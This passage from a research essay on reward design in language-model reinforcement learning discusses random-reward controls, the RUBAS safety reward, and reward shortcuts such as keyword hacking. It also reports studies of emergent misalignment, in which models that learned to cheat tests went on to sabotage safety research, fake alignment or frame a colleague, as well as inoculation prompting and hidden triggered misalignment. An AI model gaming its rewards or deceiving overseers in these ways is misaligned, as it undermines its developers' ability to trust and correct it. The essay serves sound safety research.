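Few safety studies include a control run with random rewards, but some compare reward designs carefully. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that use software tools and rewards them using a checklist written for each task. The checklist covers which tools the agent chooses, what information it passes to them, its final response and its helpfulness. GPT-5.1 writes the items, and programs check nearly all of them, for example by testing whether the agent called a forbidden tool. A second model decides only whether a response is a refusal.

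The study compares this reward with two others, also using GRPO for training. The Rule reward gives credit for refusing harmful requests without calling a tool, and for using suitable tools on other requests. The GuardModel reward is a single verdict of safe or unsafe from a classifier. Two other baselines use no reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of responses ranked by the RUBAS reward, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate safe examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

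The table gives the average risk score over four safety tests, where lower is better, followed in brackets by a score for ordinary tool use, where higher is better.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 (83.7) | 54.8 (85.3) | 37.1 (68.4) |
| Rule | 24.2 (80.8) | 26.4 (81.2) | 24.6 (0.0) |
| GuardModel | 26.0 (79.2) | 27.7 (82.3) | 20.7 (0.0) |
| DPO | 37.6 (60.7) | 11.8 (0.2) | 6.9 (0.0) |
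| Supervised | 39.1 (57.6) | 38.1 (57.0) | 36.8 (65.0) |
| RUBAS | 15.9 (79.5) | 24.8 (82.5) | 28.2 (71.0) |

The lowest risk scores for Qwen3-14B and GLM belong to broken models that repeated themselves or could no longer call tools. A model that can't call tools gets a low risk score because it can't use them to do harm. Loye and colleagues rightly exclude these broken models from the ranking, and anyone who runs a noise control should do the same, because random rewards can also break a model.

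The comparison supports RUBAS over its rivals on Qwen3-8B, where its risk score was 8.3 points below that of the Rule reward and tool use was about as good. On Qwen3-14B, the lead was only 1.6 points. The researchers ran extra seeds only when a model had broken down, so each of these scores comes from a single training run, and a lead of 1.6 points could easily be chance. They also chose the weights for the four parts of the checklist by comparing two weighting schemes on the same kind of safety and tool-use scores. The chosen scheme did better on safety by 0.1 to 3.0 points, depending on the model, which is similar in size to the lead on Qwen3-14B.

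The comparison doesn't show how much the content of any of these rewards contributed. All three GRPO rewards lowered the risk score of Qwen3-8B by at least 26.7 points, compared with 36.8 for RUBAS. This may be because all three contain information about safety, or because the runs shared a starting model, an optimizer and a set of 2,353 tasks, of which 85 percent were harmful. The scores can't separate these explanations because every reward in the comparison is informative, but a run with coin-toss or shuffled rewards could.

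The strongest evidence that the reward's content mattered comes from removing parts of the checklist. Without the part that scores the final response, which includes the check for refusals, Qwen3-8B's safety score (100 minus its risk score) fell from 84.1 to 72.1, below the 75.8 of the Rule reward. Without the part that scores the information passed to tools, safety rose to 90.3 but tool use fell to 75.7. If these differences hold up over more seeds, the reward's content affects the result. But they don't show how far noise alone would have moved the model from its starting safety score of 47.3.

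Even RUBAS and Rule differ in more than the checklist. RUBAS subtracts 0.6 when the final response contains no reasoning, while the Rule and GuardModel rewards have no such penalty. The researchers attribute the breakdown of GLM under those two rewards to their coarse scoring, but the missing penalty may have contributed. Adding it to the Rule reward would test that. The checklist also gives graded scores. When all eight attempts at a harmful task end in refusal, the Rule reward scores them equally and the group has no effect on training, but the checklist may still score them differently. Part of its advantage could therefore come from training on more groups. Shuffling the checklist scores within each group would keep those groups in training but remove the information about which attempt was safest.

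The supervised baselines are even less closely matched. The imitation examples came from another company's model. The DPO pairs came from Qwen3-8B even when training Qwen3-14B or GLM. DPO also used the learning rate chosen for GRPO, which may not suit DPO. On Qwen3-8B, DPO trained on the model's own responses, ranked by the RUBAS reward, and still ended at 37.6. This is fair evidence that the same reward works better with GRPO than with DPO under these settings.

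One of the study's examples shows why it is hard to infer the cause of safe behaviour from the behaviour itself. A user asks a phone agent to clear unnecessary files and apps. Agents trained with several of the other methods delete two apps, including a banking app, while the RUBAS agent asks which apps to remove. Loye and colleagues describe this as recognising the risk, but the agent doesn't mention risk in its written reasoning. It writes that no function can show the size of each app and asks the user for names instead, although the search function that the other agents called returns those sizes. This doesn't prove that the agent overlooked the danger, because written reasoning may not reflect what produced a response. A general reluctance to use tools would have led to the same response, though the agent's good score for ordinary tool use is evidence against that as an overall explanation.

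### When a noise run is worth its cost

Coin-toss runs need only modest compute for a model the size of Qwen3-8B. A RUBAS run on that model took about 3.5 hours on eight GPUs, so four coin-toss runs would take about 14 hours on the same machine, and eight would take about 28. Larger models need more compute, and a smaller model is an unreliable substitute because it has a different pretraining prior.

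A developer can use one set of coin-toss runs as the baseline for every reward tried with the same model, prompts and settings, because the coin does not depend on the reward under test. Shuffled runs cannot be reused this way, since each one uses the scores of a particular reward. A sensible order is to start with the better prompt, then run a short constant-reward test, and then train two models on coin tosses. If both improve as much as the original, the developer has good reason to withdraw the claim and look for another cause before running more seeds. If neither does, further runs can show whether that was due to chance.

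Some claims don't need a control run with random rewards. A company that only wants to know whether a model is safe enough to release should spend the money on more varied tests, because the answer doesn't depend on where the behaviour came from. A claim that one reward works better than another needs several runs with each, but a random-reward run wouldn't help rank them.

A noise run is also unnecessary when two informative rewards have pushed the same model in clearly different directions. In the experiment in which an agent had to respect a limit on requests, the two runs differed only in the penalty for breaking rules, so the large gap between them shows that the penalty's content mattered, subject to the usual doubt about seeds. But the researcher would still need to know how much the model would gain from the same training with a noise reward before crediting the reward with the penalised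 model's 18.8-point gain over the untrained one.

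## What follows for designing rewards

Reward design may matter little if random rewards can produce most of a gain that researchers would have credited to correct answers. The best argument for this view is that better rewards have often brought much smaller gains than other changes. A prompt of meaningless filler raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points without any training, and another 5 billion tokens of pretraining raised OLMo-2's average gain from random rewards from 4.3 to 26.8 points. By comparison, Gupta and Joshi report that replacing the rule-based checker Math-Verify as the reward with xVerify, a model that judges mathematical answers far more accurately, improved results by only 0.8 points. In another study they cover, having a small model recheck the answers that a rule had rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points.

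On this view, people credit a clever reward with a gain that almost any reward would produce in a suitable model, and even a clever reward achieves little with an unsuitable one. Developers would then do better to work on the pretraining data, the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning, and the prompts.

The small gains from better checkers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the old checkers were already good. Rule-based checkers of mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, and by Gupta and Joshi's figures they recognise 86 to 93 percent of correct ones on average. Improving such a reward is very different from removing its information about correctness. OLMo-2 at the end of main pretraining lost nearly all of its gain in arithmetic when that information was removed. A reward whose errors follow a pattern can also do much more harm than a random reward.

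### Random errors and shortcuts

Suppose a model that answers half of its problems correctly could be trained with either of two faulty rewards. The first reverses a perfect checker's verdict at random 20 percent of the time. The second matches the checker, except that it always gives 1 to a response containing a certain keyword. At the start of training, 2 percent of the model's wrong answers contain that keyword.

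| | Random reversals | Keyword shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts at the start | 20% | 1% |
| Average reward for a correct answer | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer without the keyword | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer with the keyword | 0.2 | 1 |
| Wrong verdicts if every response has the keyword and accuracy stays at 50% | 20% | 50% |

When rewards are reversed at random, a model can earn more only by being right more often. The keyword reward has an initial error rate twenty times lower, but a model can earn the maximum from it without being right at all. Once every response contains the keyword, no group produces an update and the model stops learning.

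Random reversals leave the direction of learning intact but weaken the signal. Researchers measure what remains with

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A false positive is a reward for a wrong answer, and a false negative is a missing reward for a correct one. J is the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones, so if those averages are 0.8 and 0.2, J is 0.6. Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis that predicts a model will learn at a speed proportional to J, drift when J is zero and get worse when J is negative. Rewards assigned by coin toss have a J of zero, which makes them the extreme case of random error. The keyword reward starts with a J of 0.98, which falls to zero as the keyword spreads.

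In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added errors to an accurate checker, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO, and used the original checker to track true accuracy. In some runs they rewarded 20 or 50 percent of wrong answers at random, and in others they withheld the reward from 20 or 50 percent of correct answers. The errors mostly delayed learning, and the models usually ended at about the same accuracy as with an error-free reward.

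Rewarding a keyword had very different effects, depending on the word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6 percent with the clean checker, but stalled at 64.3 percent when every response containing "Certainly" earned the reward. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. Models rewarded for "Certainly" mostly went on to reason correctly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text and made up the output.

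Shao and colleagues had also rewarded responses that contained "python", and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score rose. That model was good at predicting what its own programs would print, and the models in the arithmetic experiment evidently weren't. The two experiments also used different rewards, since Shao and colleagues required only the word. Still, the contrast suggests that a designer can't tell how much damage a shortcut will do without looking at the model.

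### When a model takes the shortcut

Egashira and colleagues explain most of these differences with two quantities. One is how often the shortcut appears in the model's responses before training. The other is its conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to the responses containing it. Suppose four of the eight responses in a group are correct, so a perfect checker would give each correct response an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If three responses contain the shortcut and only one of those is correct, the conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33.

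The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases in place of the keyword and found the following tendencies.

| Phrase before training | Appears in better answers than average | Appears in worse answers than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy stalls | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Phrase may spread, and accuracy then stalls | Phrase fades, with little effect |

The initial error rate predicted much less. In one test, the checker accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one, and accuracy stalled. The researchers then halved that range by accepting errors on only one side. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards consistently high or low estimates.

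Failing to reward correct answers did less harm, even when the failures were systematic. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language identification program fail. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

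Those errors were artificial and the task was simple, but Gupta and Joshi find similar patterns with real graders. One language model used as a judge wrongly rewarded phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. In contrast, incomplete programming tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on better tests almost unchanged. Wrong programs sometimes passed, but the model did not learn to produce more of them.

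The survey concludes that the outcome depends on the structure of the error, the model's prior and the training conditions together. The prior matters because a model can exploit an error only through behavior it is able to produce. In one study, researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Two Qwen models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

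Random errors in the reward can slow learning, which lowers the final score if training stops too early. A drift penalty can make that loss permanent by holding the model partway between its old behaviour and the behaviour the reward favours. In one study with a fixed training budget, a drift penalty and no clipping, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. So although Qwen2.5-7B lost only about four points when the reward was reversed on 40 percent of questions, that result doesn't establish a safe error rate for other models.

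The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose a classifier rewards any response that opens with an apology. Safety-trained models already apologize often, so training would quickly make them do it every time. Because an apology usually introduces a refusal, the model would score very well on harmful requests, but it would usually refuse harmless ones too. A control run with coin-toss rewards would correctly show that the reward's content had changed the model, but not whether the change was the one the designer intended.

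### The same reward under a different instruction

Even a complete description of a reward is not enough to predict what a model will learn from it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments in which models could cheat the tests on programming tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research or pretending to be aligned. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow bad habit spreads into general bad behaviour.

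The Anthropic researchers then added an instruction to the training prompts that presented cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour, tested without the instruction, fell by 75 to 90 percent, according to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), *Conditional misalignment*. Anthropic has said that it has started using this method, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude.

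The form of the update suggests why the instruction matters. Reinforcement learning makes a rewarded response more probable given its prompt. A reward of 1 for cheating therefore strengthens cheating against the user's wishes if the user asked for honest work, but strengthens something closer to following instructions if the prompt permitted cheating.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. The system prompt hinted at the available cheats. Some runs added an inoculation such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Another set of runs used the same environment with the loopholes closed.

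Across five runs in each condition, models that learned to cheat without inoculation were clearly more misaligned than models that never learned to cheat, based on a combined score from ten measures. One measure tested whether a model would frame a colleague for a legal violation to expand its own role. The inoculated models also cheated, but they scored about the same as the models that never learned to. This supports the claim that the instruction changed how far the misbehaviour spread. The reward still mattered, since closing the loopholes prevented both the cheating and its spread.

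The result does not always replicate. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiments with OLMo and gpt-oss models. The models regularly learned to cheat but became more generally misaligned only in some runs. Instructing the models to cheat, which is meant to inoculate them against broader misalignment, instead gave the highest average misalignment. In the discussion of the post, one author agreed that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions from the inoculation runs.

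### How much of the effect is inoculation?

An added instruction needs its own control, just as a reward does. Riché and Warncke found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt used only in training can stop a trait from appearing later. The model learns to show the trait when that prompt is present, so a test without the prompt misses it. Part of the apparent effect of giving a model permission to cheat might therefore come from changing the prompt between training and testing, whatever the prompt says.

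Some experiments include this control. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B to imitate programs that passed one visible test but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for that kind of program, the model later wrote more correct solutions and cheated less. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also compares inoculation with placebo prompts and finds a benefit beyond the placebo's. In its three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent.

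The method can also be selective. A parallel paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, describes training a model on responses that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always spoke Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Small changes in wording can weaken the effect, though. In an experiment on sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues told the model to behave as though the user's answer were right. When they changed "behave" to "respond", the instruction became much less effective.

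Inoculation can also leave a model with bad behaviour that stays hidden until a cue in the prompt triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure programs under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting model gave misaligned answers when its prompt described it as direct and honest, but the original model gave none under the same prompt. Training methods closer to reinforcement learning reduced the problem but did not remove it. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the test prompt repeated the training instruction, 21.6 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had learned from another model's responses, and 11.6 percent if it had learned from its own.

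These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they can't show how common hidden misalignment is after reinforcement learning with inoculation. But they are a good reason for developers to repeat safety tests with prompts that resemble the training prompts.

Suppressing a bad habit is also easier than teaching a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that a model that stops agreeing with a false claim must still reject it and give the right answer. Inoculation rarely led models to do both in a test built to prevent shortcuts. To teach correction, a developer probably still needs rewards or examples that favour it.

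### Can better pretraining data do the same work?

Critics of reward design recommend working on pretraining data instead, and inoculation offers a way to test this. If permission to cheat works as an instruction, a model might learn the same attitude from documents before reinforcement learning begins. Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents, some 200 million tokens, that presented cheating as a way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. They trained the model on these documents mixed with ordinary text.

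This changed the model's attitude on every direct test. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the ordinary cheating models.

A second set of documents, which associated reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, did steer the outcome. Consequentialist ethics judges actions by their results, and the model gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model family, and their corpus was tiny compared with the pretraining data, so a larger effort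 might succeed. For now, the experiment counts against assuming that a developer can fix the effects of a faulty reward in advance by changing the model's stated beliefs.

### What a model comes to aim at

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader prefers. The paper's method for measuring this showed that an OpenAI model's tendency to break promises depended on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. Reward-seeking in this sense is a weaker property than the one Turner's essay disputes, because a model might care about its grader's approval only as a means to something else.

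A single planted belief can't measure this. Suppose documents convince a model that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops in Python, and the model starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, it may have concluded that users like them too, or the documents may simply have brought them to mind. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model. In one set of documents, the grader preferred comprehensions and another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred loops. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The measure is

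grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the other party does

For example, if the copies used comprehensions in 80 and 30 percent of their programs, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that was merely thinking more about comprehensions would use them equally often in both cases.

The researchers measured several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run that included no safety training. Across three features of programming style, the grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. The gaps stayed small when the documents set two other parties against each other. The researchers conclude that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular. A second honesty test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern as the test on promises.

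The researchers also tested the method on models whose inclinations they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat, and that version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

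This is good evidence that the method measures something real, but the cause of the growth is less certain. The checkpoints come from one run, so comparing them can't show whether the content of the rewards or some other part of training caused it. Later checkpoints may also have learned the documents better, which would enlarge an existing preference for the grader. The small gaps between other parties don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between those parties would show no gap however well it had learned the documents.

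A more accurate grader might not solve the problem that the measurement reveals. An honest model and one that is honest only when a reward seems likely would get the same score on graded answers, so more training on that score may not favor one over the other.

### Larger models and longer runs

Most of the gains from random rewards appeared in open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters after a few hundred steps of training. The research on faulty rewards has similar limits. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

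Longer runs suggest that a reward's content matters more as training continues. One study planted eight biases in a judge. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, so a run of 50 steps would have made all eight look harmless. Rewards that a model generates for itself show a similar change. Shao and colleagues' majority-vote reward raised scores by 27.1 points in 300 steps. In larger training runs by another group, every reward of this general type eventually led to collapse, even the most stable by about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

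These results don't show what random rewards would do in longer runs, because a reward assigned at random offers no shortcut to exploit. Random drift would continue, and in OLMo-2 it often erased earlier gains. A larger model may also have more useful habits for random rewards to bring out, so scale could increase the training effect as well as the content effect.

The evidence from leading companies concerns informative rewards. The o3 checkpoints and Anthropic's production tasks both suggest that long training on such rewards can change a model in ways its developers did not intend. Model size alone is a poor predictor of these changes. When Golechha and colleagues told models about the available cheats in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b learned to use them but showed only a minimal rise in broader misalignment, less than most of the smaller models. It would be unsafe to assume that the coin-toss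 results either disappear at larger scale or apply there unchanged.

### What a designer should change

The evidence partly supports the case against reward design. A developer should first sample the model's responses to the training prompts, because a reward can't reinforce behaviour the model never produces. If the intended behaviour is absent, worked examples or partial credit will probably help more than a more accurate grader. If it is already common, the developer should test whether a better prompt is enough.

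The developer can use the same samples to find shortcuts. A trusted grader, such as a careful human reviewer, can score a few hundred responses, and the developer can then look for features that the cheaper grader favours for the wrong reason. Shortcuts that are common and accompany bad responses are the most urgent to fix. Rare ones may never matter, but the developer should check again as training changes the responses. Reducing the average error rate can wait, unless errors are so frequent that J is close to zero.

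If some errors are unavoidable, a grader that misses good responses is usually safer than one that accepts bad ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming experiment in which two noisy rewards had the same J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were missed rewards and 14.6 when most were undeserved ones, compared with 20.8 without noise. The larger risk is that the model learns to seek out undeserved rewards. For safety, missed rewards also do harm if they fall mainly on helpful answers to harmless requests, so the developer needs to examine both kinds of error separately for each type of request.

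A trusted grader can also score some of the training steps. When Egashira and colleagues used the accurate checker once every ten steps, models that would have stalled mostly recovered. Preventing a collapse required an accurate check every two steps. In most cases the models still used the shortcut, but they learned to combine it with correct answers. Using a trusted grader may be worthwhile for a short list of dangerous behaviours, even if it is too expensive for all of training.

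Repairing the grader helps, but only against known weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained on the phrases that had fooled it. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that the judge's false positives had caused, but a new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judge between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time.

Developers should design the instruction and the reward together. If a programming task has loopholes that nobody can close, asking the model for honest work while rewarding cheating is probably the worst combination. Telling the model what the tests actually reward may limit the damage, but the developer should compare this instruction with an unrelated one of similar length, then test the model with and without the instruction. Closing the loopholes is better where possible, because a model trained with this instruction has still practised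 cheating.

Finally, tests of the trained model should vary what it believes about grading. For an honesty reward, developers could compare its behavior in scenarios where a grader seems to reward honesty, where a grader seems to reward finishing the task, and where there is no sign of a grader. Models can doubt claims in a prompt, so finding no difference is only weak reassurance. A stronger test is to fine-tune copies of the model on documents that make contrasting claims about grading, which a developer with access to the model's parameters can do with checkpoints during training.

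### What a paper or safety report may claim

The developer's model made fewer false reports about failed uploads after training with an honesty classifier. Without further experiments, the developer can write that false reports on this test fell after this model was trained with this reward and these prompts. Writing "our honesty reward reduces deception" would also attribute the fall to the reward's content, extend the result to other models, and treat one kind of false report as deception in general.

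Training runs with random rewards, a comparison with a simpler reward, and results from a second model family can each support a stronger claim, provided the paper reports the number of runs and how much their results vary. A claim that the model has become honest also needs tests in which lying would be advantageous and nothing indicates to the model that honesty is being graded.

A paper should describe the grader as carefully as the model. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the grader's version and settings, with separate rates for undeserved and missed rewards, measured on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. They also ask for results from both the final and best checkpoints, and for baselines trained with random and format rewards. For a safety reward, it would also be useful to include the full training instructions, since the same scores can have different effects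 under different instructions.

A company's safety report doesn't need to explain why a model behaves safely unless it cites the reward as a reason to expect the next model to be safe too. In that case, the report needs evidence that the reward's content produced the behaviour. Even with that evidence, the company should test the next model.
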